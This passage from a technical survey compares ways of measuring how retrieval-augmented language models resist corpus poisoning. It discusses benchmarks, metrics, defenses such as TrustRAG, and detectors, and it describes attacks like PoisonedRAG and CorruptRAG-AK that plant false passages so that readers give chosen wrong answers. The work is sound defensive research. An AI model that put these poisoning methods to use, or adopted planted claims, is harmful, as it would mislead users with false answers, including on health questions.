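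The prompt explains the apparent collapse in the last row. It told the reader to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and to say "Not enough information" otherwise. The reader followed that instruction in all 147 runs, although it could answer most of the questions from memory, so the result is not evidence that irrelevant text confused it. The instruction also makes the six-point gap harder to interpret. A reader with no context cannot follow it, so the closed-book runs needed a different prompt, and the comparison mixes the effect of the passages with the effect of the wording.

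Under such an instruction, a false passage competes only with the other passages, not with what the reader learned in training. The PoisonedRAG experiments used a similar prompt, which may explain part of the attack's high success rate.

### Which source the prompt puts first

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, measured how much this kind of instruction matters. They first asked each model every question without documents and noted which ones it answered correctly. Then they took a passage that supported the right answer and edited one assertion so that the passage supported a chosen wrong answer of the same type. In the carol passage, that would mean changing only "Dix" to "Newton".

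Their main measure is the *misleading rate*. If $K$ is the set of questions that the model answered correctly without documents, then

$$\text{misleading rate} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q\in K}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{the answer matches the planted one and not the right one}\right]$$

The attack success rate counts all attacked questions, including ones the reader would have got wrong anyway. The misleading rate excludes those questions and counts only the planted error. But it treats a lucky guess as knowledge, especially on multiple-choice questions, because one correct closed-book answer puts a question in $K$.

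The prompts came in two versions. The strict version made the documents "the primary source of truth", even where they appeared mistaken. The soft version told the model to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts". In one case, Llama-3-8B received the same edited passage under both. It kept its correct answer, *Tomb Raider*, with the soft prompt and switched to the planted *Uncharted* with the strict one. Zhou and colleagues picked that case afterwards as an illustration, but the averages point the same way. These are misleading rates on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the edited assertion:

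| Type of system | Strict | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Seven large models reached through an API, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four search agents trained by reinforcement learning | 48.0% | 37.6% |

As expected, a model follows the documents more often when told to trust them. Across the three main datasets, changing the wording of one instruction moved the average misleading rate by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points. The misleading rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so rates from papers that use different prompts are not directly comparable.

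Even the strongest group abandoned about one correct answer in ten under the soft prompt, after one altered assertion. The search agents did worst, but the experiment cannot establish whether this is because their training rewards the use of retrieved text. These agents differ from the other systems in many ways, and each model's rate covers a different set of questions.

Zhou and colleagues also moved the edited sentence to the beginning, middle or end of its passage. On average, models adopted the planted answer most often when it came at the end. A follow-up with 300 questions for each of two models confirmed this under the strict prompt, with adoption rates 10.9 and 9.6 points higher at the end than in the middle, but did not confirm a difference between the beginning and the middle. Experiments that always put the false claim in the last sentence will therefore tend to find higher adoption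 rates than those that put it in the middle.

Six annotators checked a sample of 1,000 edited passages and judged that 88.1% supported the wrong answer, kept the relation in the question, read fluently and did not leak the right answer. Dropping the passages that failed any of these checks widened the gap between the prompts from 12.3 to 12.8 points.

A low misleading rate is not always good news. A reader that ignored every passage would score zero, and it would also be useless for anything that changed after its training. The experimenter therefore needs a second number, the share of questions that the reader first got wrong and then got right with clean evidence. In a separate test of two compressed 8-billion-parameter models on 500 questions, Zhou and colleagues measured both:

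| Model | Misled, soft | Misled, strict | Corrected, soft | Corrected, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.5% | 64.5% | 72.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 63.8% | 72.9% | 73.0% |

The strict prompt made both models easier to mislead and did not detectably increase corrections. Letting the models use their own knowledge therefore did little harm on these questions. That may not hold for questions about a company's internal documents, where a model's own knowledge is more likely to be missing or out of date.

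The absolute rates are less reliable than the differences. Llama-3-8B's misleading rates on TriviaQA were about 26% (soft) and 38% (strict) in the main experiment, but 50.5% and 64.5% in the 500-question test. The second test used a compressed copy of the model, a different selection of questions and a different way of varying position, any of which could have contributed to the higher rates.

### False statements and clutter

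Different faults in a passage do very different amounts of damage. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, a benchmark unrelated to the similarly named work by Zhou and colleagues, compared four of them. They started from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. A language model, Claude 3 Haiku, helped turn each of 14,042 questions into a short reference article and then produced twelve damaged versions of it, one for each combination of four faults and three levels of severity:

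- In *factual corruption*, the article names a wrong option as the correct one.
- In *contradiction injection*, the article keeps the right answer but gains a sentence asserting a different one.
- In a *numeric typo*, a figure in the answer changes, but the article still points to the right option.
- In *relevance poisoning*, the article keeps the right answer and gains two or three off-topic sentences.

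The last fault's name is misleading because those articles still contain correct evidence, so the benchmark has no irrelevant control. The benchmark also simulates neglected collections more than attacks, since its faults represent outdated entries, scanning errors and conflicting sources.

All 182,546 articles went into one index. For each question, the retriever returned five articles, and a filter limited it to one fault at one severity. The contexts were therefore controlled, although the experimenters did not pick each passage by hand. Five models answered 700 questions under 15 conditions, which gives 52,500 evaluations. The table shows accuracy, averaged over the three severities where they apply:

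| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 86.7% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Clean | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Off-topic sentences | 98.2% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Numeric typo | 92.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
| Contradiction | 51.0% | 89.2% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
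| Factual corruption | 52.2% | 74.7% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| All versions mixed | 82.4% | 95.0% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 74.7% |

The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scores 42.3% without documents, 98.6% with clean ones and 27.2% with factually corrupted ones. It gains more from retrieval than any other model and scores lowest when the documents are false. Although 27.2% is close to chance with four options, a model that always copied the false article would score close to zero, so Llama 3.1 8B often followed the false text but still got some questions right.

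The clean scores greatly overstate how well the models would do with real passages, which rarely answer a question so directly. Yang and colleagues made the articles from the test questions, and each clean article contains the question, the phrase "the correct answer is" and the right option, which is also marked with an asterisk in the list of choices. A model only has to copy the answer, which is why models whose closed-book scores differ by 44 points score within 1.4 points of each other with clean articles. The false articles name the wrong option in the same authoritative form, which probably makes them more persuasive than ordinary errors. The drop from clean to corrupted is therefore likely to be larger than it would be with natural text, and the comparison between faults is the more reliable result.

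In that comparison, off-topic sentences lowered scores by at most 4.6 points and numeric typos by at most 10, while contradictions lowered them by between 10.5 and 66.9 points and factual corruption by between 25.0 and 71.4. Reader models handle clutter around a correct statement much better than a fluent false statement.

The contradiction row best supports the reading view, because those articles still contain the right answer. Four of the five models did worse with such an article than with no documents at all. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 86.7% to 51.0%. Only Claude Opus 4.6 did better with the article, scoring 89.2% against 78.6% closed-book. A survival count based on whether the context contains the correct statement would mark all these cases as safe.

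Severity had less effect than the type of fault. For four of the five models, moderate contradictions did more damage than subtle or obvious ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.1% on moderate contradictions, 55.7% on subtle ones and 56.1% on obvious ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that stress tests should include plausible contradictions as well as extreme ones. However, the severity labels are the levels Claude 3 Haiku was instructed to write, and no human checked them, so the pattern may reflect how that model wrote the text.

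In the last row, with the filter off, about 79% of the retrieved articles were damaged versions, yet every model did far better than with factual corruption alone. One reason is that nine of the twelve damaged versions of each article still name the right option as correct, although three of those nine also assert a wrong one. A score from a mixed collection depends heavily on the mix, and Yang and colleagues warn against treating such a score as a worst case.

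The number of false passages matters as well, and here Fasolino's experiment adds something, because it logged every edit. The experiment changed names or numbers, or inserted a "not", in up to three of the three retrieved passages:

| Passages actually altered | Correct answers lost | Answers that declined | Answers that repeated the false detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 31.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 34.8% | 10.8% |
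| 2 | 54.0% | 46.0% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 62.9% | 15.2% |

The first column of results covers only questions that the reader answered correctly with clean passages. The 72% there includes refusals, so it is not an attack success rate. With three altered passages, the reader declined far more often than it repeated the false detail. But in 57.6% of the answers that repeated a false detail, it also declined to commit to that detail, so a refusal does not prove that the reader rejected the false text.

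The log was necessary because the edits often failed. A rule that changes numbers can't alter a passage that has none, and when the experiment called for three altered passages, the number rule changed all three in only 6% of cases. In an earlier version of the study, a rounding rule always altered at least one passage, so the published "clean" baseline included altered passages, and Fasolino withdrew several conclusions based on that analysis. Even in the corrected table, the rows contain different mixes of questions, since some passages offer more to edit than others. The rise from row to row is too steep for these differences to explain fully, but the exact percentages apply only to one small model and 37 questions.

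### Knowing the answer is not enough

Closed-book accuracy cannot replace a test with false passages. In the results from Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B beats Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.5 points closed-book but trails it by 45 points under factual corruption. Five models are too few to establish a general rule about how closed-book accuracy relates to robustness.

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) found a similar split within single models on health questions in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*. They took 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other treatments from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Each question asks whether a treatment works, and human assessors had already labeled documents about it as helpful or harmful. The harmful documents are real web pages and news articles with wrong medical claims,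 so they are more natural than an edited sentence or a rewritten exam question.

The researchers gave each reader one document at a time. Besides the human-written documents, they used six kinds of adversarial document that language models had written in earlier work. The table shows accuracy on neutrally worded questions for two of the six readers, with the most damaging adversarial kind, which a model wrote from scratch to support the wrong answer:

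| Document in the context | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-4.1, other health | GPT-5, COVID-19 | GPT-5, other health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 88.9% | 86.3% | 81.6% |
| Helpful | 95.3% | 98.2% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Harmful, human-written | 70.3% | 37.7% | 80.2% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial | 19.2% | 4.4% | 31.1% | 2.6% |

Without documents, GPT-4.1 does about equally well on questions about COVID-19 and questions about other treatments. With one harmful document, it loses 16 points on the COVID-19 questions and 51 points on the others. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest this is because developers trained these models more heavily against pandemic misinformation. That is plausible, but the study did not test it, and the documents for the two sets of questions come from different sources. The scores without documents are based on only 22 and 27 questions.

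Adversarial documents sometimes did less damage than real harmful ones. On the general health questions, GPT-4.1 scored 37.7% with human-written harmful documents, but 60.7% and 62.9% with two kinds of adversarial document that a model had made by rewording existing harmful documents. Adversarial documents written from scratch did the most damage for every reader. A test that uses only one kind of false document can therefore make the same reader look fairly safe or almost defenceless, depending on the kind.

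The wording of the question also affected accuracy. Amirshahi and colleagues compared neutral questions with ones that leaned towards the right or the wrong answer, for instance by mentioning a doctor's advice or expressing doubt. Without documents, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the general health questions ranged from 92.5% when the wording leaned towards the right answer to 66.7% when it leaned towards the wrong one. With a harmful document, it ranged from 50.9% to 32.6%. With the strongest adversarial documents, it was below 5% whatever the wording. A fixed-context test should therefore keep the question constant as well as the passages.

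All these health results come from contexts with a single document. Adding a helpful document beside the adversarial one restored a good part of the lost accuracy, whichever document came first.

### Why ordinary retrieval looks safer

Cao and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,500 questions with passages that two standard retrievers had found in Wikipedia. The contexts held between 5 and 100 passages, in three different orders. Their first measure, the *no-degradation rate*, is the share of cases in which the answer with passages is at least as good as the answer without:

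$$\text{no-degradation rate} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{q,k,o}\mathbb{1}\left[f(q,k,o)\ge f(q,0)\right]$$

Here $f$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $k$ is the number of passages, $o$ is their order, $f(q,0)$ is the closed-book result and $Z$ is the number of combinations. A second measure checks that adding passages does not make an answer worse, and a third checks that reordering them does not change the answer. Every model scored above 80% on all three, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Cao and colleagues conclude that developers can use retrieval without worrying much about how many passages to include or how to order them.

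This does not conflict with the results on false passages, because Cao and colleagues state that the robustness they measure does not cover deliberate corruption. Their passages came from a corpus they treat as credible, so a bad passage was usually off-topic and seldom a fluent argument for a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues also found that off-topic text does little harm. Both sets of results make sense if current readers are good at skipping useless text but poor at rejecting false text.

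The measures also have different denominators. The no-degradation rate counts a question as a success if the reader gets it wrong both with and without passages, so a reader that is always wrong would score 100%. The misleading rate includes only questions that the reader first answered correctly. Mistral-Large, for example, did worse with passages than closed-book on about 14% of all questions. If a reader answers 70% of questions correctly closed-book, losing 14% of the total means losing a fifth of its correct answers. This may also be why some larger models had lower no-degradation rates than smaller ones, since a reader with more correct answers has more that passages can turn wrong.

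Mistral-Large also did worse overall with retrieved passages than without them, even though nobody had tampered with the corpus. Cao and colleagues tried a remedy in which the reader first drafts an answer from its own knowledge and then sees the draft alongside the passages. This made answers more stable, but it seemed to limit the best accuracy the models could reach. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear loss of corrections when the prompt let models prefer their own knowledge.

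### Would a deployed system ever produce these contexts?

The obvious objection to fixed contexts is that the experimenter invents them. Cao and colleagues themselves argue that synthetic contexts differ from what a retriever returns from a credible corpus. No real collection contains thousands of articles built from the questions used to test the model. Yin and colleagues found that an attack on shopping assistants can lose most of its success when its content must first be retrieved.

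Amirshahi and colleagues list as a limitation that their study assumes documents have already been retrieved. In one more realistic test, a reranker chose the ten best segments from all the helpful, harmful and adversarial documents for a question. About 92% to 94% of the chosen segments were adversarial, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on neutral questions fell to 24.9% for COVID-19 and 13.0% for other treatments. But more than three-quarters of the documents the reranker chose from were adversarial, so the experiment does not show how often a real corpus would yield so many adversarial segments.

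The objection is right about frequencies. A fixed-context test cannot estimate how often a system will give a false answer, because it sets the contexts by hand. What it can estimate is the chance of a false answer once a certain kind of context has arisen. The overall rate combines the two:

$$P(\text{false answer}) = \sum_{c} P(c)\,P(\text{false answer}\mid c)$$

where $c$ runs over kinds of context, such as "evidence and poison" or "poison, no evidence". A retrieval test supplies $P(c)$ and a fixed-context test supplies the other factor. Suppose retrieval gives 55% of attacked questions both evidence and poison and the other 45% only poison. If a reader gives the false answer in 30% of the first group and 80% of the second, the system gives it on 52.5% of questions. Improving the reader on mixed contexts can then remove at most 16.5 of those points, because the other 36 come from contexts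 with no correct evidence.

This calculation works only if the contexts in the reading test resemble those that retrieval produces. An experimenter can arrange this by running the real retriever on the poisoned corpus, saving the contexts and giving them to each reader, along with versions in which irrelevant passages replace the planted ones. The saved text should keep any site names and dates that the deployed reader would see. Zhou and colleagues numbered their passages but told the models that the numbers did not indicate credibility, so those models had to judge mostly from the content.

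On Natural Questions, the PoisonedRAG attack produced contexts made up almost entirely of false passages. Such contexts would be unusual in ordinary use, and a reviewer might dismiss them as artificial, but their rarity in normal traffic is weak evidence that they will stay rare when someone is trying to create them.

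## The view that the final answer is what counts

On this view, the measurement that matters is the rate of false answers, which a developer can measure directly with an end-to-end test. Users see only the answer, so a planted passage misleads them only if it changes the answer, and a correct passage helps them only if the reader model uses it. The test covers every stage, so the developer doesn't have to estimate separately how often each kind of context arises.

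Judging systems by their final answers also allows comparisons between systems that have few steps in common. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested four designs on 921 questions from Natural Questions, all with GPT-5-mini. The plain design passes the top ten passages to the reader. The agentic design lets the model search again in its own words. In the debate design, ten copies of the model each read one passage and then exchange answers over several rounds. The recursive design typically takes in about 2,600 passages and writes code to filter and compare them. Korn kept only questions for which the clean top ten held correct evidence, and planted one passage per question using CorruptRAG-AK, an attack whose text presents the right answer as outdated.

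| Design | Right answers, clean corpus | Attacker's answer, among questions answered correctly on the clean corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 24.4% |

Poison exposure was about 100% for all four designs, so it could not have been used to distinguish them. It was also awkward to define. Korn counted only the first search for the agentic design, but the whole enlarged context for the recursive one.

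The answers alone do not explain why the designs differ, though. The recursive design may resist poisoning because one false passage among thousands carries little weight, or because its code compares passages well, and Korn notes that the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. In a second test, with false passages that Korn had not optimized for retrieval, the recursive design gave the attacker's answer on 18.7% of questions and the agentic one on 11.4%. But the recursive design retrieved the false passage 94.5% of the time, against roughly 61.5% for the agentic one. On questions where a design retrieved the false passage and had answered correctly with the clean corpus, the rates were nearly equal, at 16.1% and 14.9%.

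### The RSB benchmark

Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare, so Zhang, Xin and colleagues built RAG Security Bench (RSB) to test attacks and defenses under the same conditions (*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, May 2025). Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

RSB covers 13 attacks. Seven are meant to produce a chosen wrong answer, three to make the system refuse to answer a chosen question, and three to make it refuse to answer any question that contains a trigger phrase. RSB also includes seven defenses and five question sets (NQ, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO, SQuAD and BoolQ), each with two enlarged versions. In the default system, the retriever passes five passages to GPT-4o-mini. For each type of attack, Zhang and colleagues chose 100 questions per set on which the unattacked system did not already give the attacker's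 answer. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each output matched the right answer or the attacker's.

Most attacks worked well on the original question sets. The black-box PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 62% of NQ questions, far below the 97% in the original experiments. Zhang and colleagues trace much of this gap to the model that writes the planted texts. When GPT-4.1 wrote them instead of GPT-4o-mini, with the same reader, the rate was 84%. They kept GPT-4o-mini because one run on NQ cost about $10, compared with $96 for GPT-4.1. A shared benchmark makes the success rates comparable with each other, but their absolute level still depends on choices such as which model writes the planted texts.

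The enlarged versions contain extra texts that support the right answer, five per question in the medium version and thirty in the large one. Attack success fell sharply:

| Attack on NQ | Original | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that enriching a corpus with correct texts is a simple layer of defense. But GPT-4o-mini wrote those texts, and each begins with the target question, as PoisonedRAG's planted texts do to rank highly. Ordinary correct documents rarely match a question so closely. In the large version, the F1 score for retrieving PoisonedRAG's planted texts fell from 0.96 to 0.19, which means that much of the protection came from displacing the planted texts from the retrieved results. Adding thirty ordinary documents on the subject might achieve much less.

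The next table shows the seven defenses against black-box PoisonedRAG on the original NQ set. Without an attack or a defense, the system answered 82% of these questions correctly.

| Defense | Attacker's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 27% |
| Paraphrasing (rewords the question before the search) | 62% | 25% |
| InstructRAG (has the reader explain how it used the passages) | 57% | 39% |
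| AstuteRAG (merges the passages with the model's own knowledge) | 58% | 39% |
| RobustRAG (reads each passage separately, then combines the results) | 31% | 43% |
| Perplexity filter (removes unnatural text) | 60% | 27% |
| Norm filter (removes texts with unusually large vectors) | 61% | 27% |
| TrustRAG (filters the passages, then lets the model weigh the rest against its own knowledge) | 5% | 68% |

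TrustRAG nearly eliminates the attacker's answer, but accuracy is still 14 points below the level without an attack. The loss of accuracy is clearer where an attack fails even without a defense. The Phantom attack never succeeded on HotpotQA, with or without TrustRAG, but accuracy was 97% without the defense and 59% with it. Reporting only the attack success rate would have hidden this 38-point loss.

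Planted texts also worked against many of the six more elaborate designs in RSB. FLARE, which searches only when the model is unsure of its first answer, was more robust because it often skipped the search. Attacks were weaker in long conversations, where the system rewords the question before searching. Systems that retrieve images and agents that retrieve from memory remained vulnerable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was markedly more resistant than the other nine readers tested on NQ.

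### Four runs of the same question

Two systems with equal rates may fail on different questions. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong therefore run each question on the clean corpus and the poisoned one, with and without a defense, and save all four answers. The question, the attacker's answer, the reader and its settings stay the same across the four runs.

Let $T_{sd}$ be 1 if an answer counts as the attacker's and 0 otherwise. The subscript $s$ is $c$ for the clean corpus or $p$ for the poisoned one, and $d$ is 0 without the defense or 1 with it. Let $r_{sd}$ be the average of $T_{sd}$ over all $n$ questions. The share of attacks *prevented*, $P$, and the share of failures *introduced*, $J$, are

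$$P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_q \mathbb{1}[T_{p0}=1,\;T_{p1}=0] \qquad J=\frac{1}{n}\sum_q \mathbb{1}[T_{p0}=0,\;T_{p1}=1]$$

The net reduction is

$$N = P - J = r_{p0} - r_{p1}$$

The last equality holds because questions whose label stays the same cancel out. Two ordinary attack success rates are therefore enough to find $N$, but finding $P$ and $J$ requires matched answers.

Dahal and Xiong tested 100 questions from HotpotQA, with five passages in the context and Llama-3-8B as the reader. With one planted passage per question and an adapted version of TrustRAG, matching on the attacker's answer as a string gave these counts:

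| | Attacker's answer with TrustRAG | Not with TrustRAG | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer without a defense | 40 | 20 (prevented) | 60 |
| Not without a defense | 20 (introduced) | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

TrustRAG prevented 20 target answers and introduced 20, so the total stayed at 60 and $N=0$. Some papers use a measure that leaves out the introduced ones. *InceptionRAG* (2026) tests defenses against its new attack only on questions where the attack has already succeeded. With the counts above, its "bypass rate" would be 40 out of 60, or 67%, and TrustRAG would seem to have stopped a third of the attacks.

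The clean runs show what the defense does when there is nothing to defend against. Dahal and Xiong define the change there as $H = r_{c1} - r_{c0}$. They also compute how much the defense shrinks the effect of poisoning:

$$\Gamma = (r_{p0}-r_{c0})-(r_{p1}-r_{c1}) = N+H$$

For TrustRAG, the clean count rose from 17 to 29, so $H=12$ percentage points and $\Gamma=12$. The gap between clean and poisoned runs fell from 43 points to 31 only because the clean runs got worse, so the positive $\Gamma$ does not indicate protection here. Dahal and Xiong therefore report $N$, $H$ and $\Gamma$ together with the absolute rate under attack.

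### Mentioning an answer and endorsing it

These counts rely on string matching, which can score an answer as a successful attack even when it rejects the attacker's claim, as happened with the *Phantom of the Opera* answer. Answering the carol question with "One source credits John Newton, but the author was William Chatterton Dix" would also count as a successful attack, because it contains Newton's name.

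Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers whose label had changed. They confirmed 16 of the 20 cases in which TrustRAG appeared to prevent a failure, but only 6 of the 20 in which it appeared to introduce one. In the other 14, the defended answer mentioned the attacker's claim but questioned or rejected it. By this count, TrustRAG reduced failures by ten among those 40 pairs, whereas the original labels showed no net change.

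String matching did reasonably well in the original *PoisonedRAG* experiments, where its rates for the black-box attack were within five points of human evaluation for all five readers checked. Those systems had no defense and were instructed to answer briefly. TrustRAG's answers on a separate set of clean questions had a median length of 170.5 words, which leaves far more room to discuss a claim without accepting it. String matching penalizes a defense that explains a disagreement between sources, because the explanation usually has to name the false answer.

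Dahal and Xiong then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each saved answer endorsed the attacker's claim. The table's judged counts exclude answers the judge marked "uncertain". All four columns are out of 100 questions, with one planted passage per question. KeywordAgg is an adapted version of RobustRAG, and the prompt control only warns the reader about unreliable evidence.

| Defense | HotpotQA, string | HotpotQA, judged | NQ, string | NQ, judged |
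|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| KeywordAgg | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| Prompt control | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

On HotpotQA, TrustRAG has no effect when measured by string matching, but by the judge's labels it reduces endorsements from 35 to 11. That drop of 24 is larger than the ten in the manual check, partly because the check covered only pairs of answers whose string label had changed. It therefore excluded any pair in which both answers contain the string but the undefended one endorses the claim and the defended one rejects it. The judge was uncertain about ten of the TrustRAG answers, and counting them all as endorsements would raise the total from 11 to 21, still below 35.

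On NQ, KeywordAgg looks slightly better than TrustRAG by string matching but clearly worse by judged endorsement. Among the 77 questions where the judge gave a clear verdict for both systems, TrustRAG's endorsement rate was 14.3 points lower (95% interval 3.9 to 24.3). The prompt control increased the counts under both scoring methods, so warning this reader model about bad sources seems to have made it more likely to repeat their claims.

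Saving only part of a response can also distort a string count. An early version of the software saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's final response, which gave HotpotQA counts of 23 with one planted passage and 26 with five. With the full responses restored, the counts rose to 60 and 91.

In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026), rescoring the results with a language model judge did not change the ranking of the defenses. This seems to be evidence for the other side, but the judge still counted an attack as successful if the response included the attacker's answer. It handles differences in wording better than string matching, but it may not distinguish mentioning an answer from endorsing it. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) switched to a judge for a different reason, because string matching finds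 the target answer "no" inside "I do not know".

Other papers define a successful attack differently. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) counts a success only if the response contains the attacker's answer and not the correct one. This rule would score the Newton and Dix sentence correctly, but it would also count a response that rejects Newton without naming Dix. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) requires a judge to find that the response endorses the attacker's answer. These rules can give different success rates for the same outputs, so a rate means little unless the paper states its rule.

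Judges make mistakes too. A manual review for *Logic Hijacking of RAG* found that 98% of 150 randomly chosen verdicts were correct. Dahal and Xiong audited a harder sample, with extra cases where labels had changed or the judge had been uncertain. Human labels matched 64 of the judge's 69 clear verdicts on endorsement, but the judge had been uncertain about another 26 outputs. It did worse at recognizing correct answers, and could not reach a verdict on 147 of TrustRAG's answers to 200 clean HotpotQA questions. The drop in endorsement therefore does not show that TrustRAG gave users the right answer more often. Vague replies or refusals could explain some of the drop, and *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* found that none of the papers it reviewed reports the share of refusals.

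### Removing passages to find the cause

The four runs show that an answer changed, but not which passages changed it. Dahal and Xiong therefore saved the contexts and ran the reader again on parts of them. In one control, they removed every planted passage, left the others in order and retrieved no replacements. If the attacker's answer disappears, it depended on the planted text. In another, they gave the reader one planted passage at a time, with no other passages.

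| Under string matching | HotpotQA, one planted | HotpotQA, five planted | NQ, one planted | NQ, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer | 60 | 96 | 64 | 92 |
| New, compared with the clean run | 46 | 79 | 62 | 90 |
| New, and gone once the planted text is removed | 45 | 74 | 60 | 87 |
| One planted passage alone is enough | 57 | 96 | 60 | 91 |

In the first column, 14 of the 60 target answers also appeared in the clean run, so a plain attack success rate overstates the attack's effect. Removing the planted text eliminated nearly all the rest, even though any evidence it had pushed out was still missing. The false text itself, and not just the missing evidence, therefore caused those answers.

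The last row shows that a single planted passage is almost always persuasive by itself, so these attacks rarely need several to reinforce each other. But that control doesn't test how the same passage would do against correct evidence, because the reader is given no other passage.

With five planted passages on HotpotQA, the planted text filled the whole context for every question. Removing it left the context empty, so the control was in effect a closed-book run.

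### When a false passage needs a true one

The same method can also detect failures in which a planted passage causes a wrong answer only in combination with a legitimate one. In the earlier birthplace question, suppose a true passage names Dix as the carol's author, and a planted one gives a false birthplace for Dix without mentioning the carol. A reader that cannot identify the carol's author on its own needs both passages to reach the false answer.

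Dahal and Xiong call their test for this the *split-knowledge probe*. Let $A$ be the legitimate passage, $B$ the planted one and $\mathcal{H}$ the rest of the context. They run the reader on four contexts:

$$A+B+\mathcal{H},\quad A+\mathcal{H},\quad B+\mathcal{H},\quad \mathcal{H}$$

A case is *strict* if the attacker's answer appears only with the first of the four contexts. If the answer also appears with $B+\mathcal{H}$, the true passage was not needed to produce it.

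Strict cases were rare. Of 311 HotpotQA questions prepared for the probe, Llama-3-8B gave the attacker's answer on 27, and 7 of those were strict. In 17 of the 27, the planted passage was enough by itself. The retriever returned both $A$ and $B$ for only 149 questions, which limited the number of possible cases. With a different retriever there were 2 strict cases, and with the larger Llama-3.1-70B there were none. A larger model may already have the fact in $A$ stored in its weights, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

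Even a few strict cases matter for how to interpret evidence survival. The Dix passage is true and relevant, so it is right to count it as surviving evidence when it reaches the context, but the error also depends on it. If the context also holds a passage with Dix's real birthplace, the evidence is complete and the question counts as a success in the evidence survival rate, although the system may still answer wrongly. A filter that deleted the Dix passage would lower the attack success rate by removing correct evidence. One measure can therefore improve while the other worsens, and a developer who tracks only the attack success rate could mistake a loss of correct evidence for better protection.

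Defenses had mixed results on the probe. TrustRAG stopped 6 of the 7 strict cases, but the total number of target answers rose from 27 to 37. These counts are based on string matching, so some of the added answers may mention the false claim without endorsing it.

### A detector that works until the attack grows

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that examine the context before the reader sees it and make the system abstain if something looks wrong. The two best detectors use the gap between retrieval scores and the spread of those scores. Dahal and Xiong set each threshold so that about 1% of clean questions would trigger a false alarm.

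With one planted passage on HotpotQA, both detectors caught 59 of the 60 target answers, but with five they caught none of 96. The detectors rely on contrast between passage scores, which five planted passages probably remove because they fill the context and have similar scores, whereas a single one scores well above the four ordinary passages next to it.

Even with the threshold loosened to a nominal false-alarm rate of 20%, none of the six detectors caught more than 4 of the 96. On NQ, the gap detector was already weaker with one planted passage, catching 32 of 64 target answers, and with five it caught 1 of 92. Its detection rate also collapsed with Mistral-7B as the reader, from 78 of 80 with one planted passage to none of 100 with five.

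Testing this detector at a single poison budget could have made it look almost perfect or completely useless, depending on the budget. The false-alarm rate also matters, since a detector that flags every context would catch all 60. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* surveyed 21 published evaluations of defenses and found that 12 report no false-alarm rate at the threshold they use.

### Why answers still have to be measured

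The exact figures from Dahal and Xiong apply to a narrow set of systems. They tested the poisoning attack on 100 questions per dataset, and each group of ten questions shared the same planted passages. Their main reader was a small open model with 8 billion parameters. They used the 70-billion-parameter model only to check the attacks, and Mistral-7B only to check the attacks and detectors. They adapted the defenses to a common setup and say the results are not exact reproductions of the originals. The 95% interval for TrustRAG's net effect in the 20-and-20 example runs from 12 points worse to 13 points better, so the string counts do not establish that the net effect was small.

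Answers are still worth measuring, and the four-run protocol itself relies on them. The objection is to reducing them to one rate, under one scoring rule and one poison budget. A test of retrieval alone could not have shown that the prompt control increased endorsement, because that defense leaves the retrieved passages unchanged. A fixed-context test could show this, but only by scoring answers.

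The context record adds information that the answers lack. Dahal and Xiong sorted the HotpotQA questions with one planted passage by how much of the labeled correct evidence had remained in the context:

| Correct evidence in the context | Questions | Attacker's answer (string match) |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 21 | 10 (48%) |
| Some of it | 57 | 31 (54%) |
| None | 22 | 19 (86%) |

The attacker's answer appeared much more often when no evidence remained, as expected under the retrieval view. But it also appeared in ten of the 21 cases with complete evidence. Some of those ten answers may have mentioned the attacker's claim only to reject it.

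## The view that only a proven bound counts

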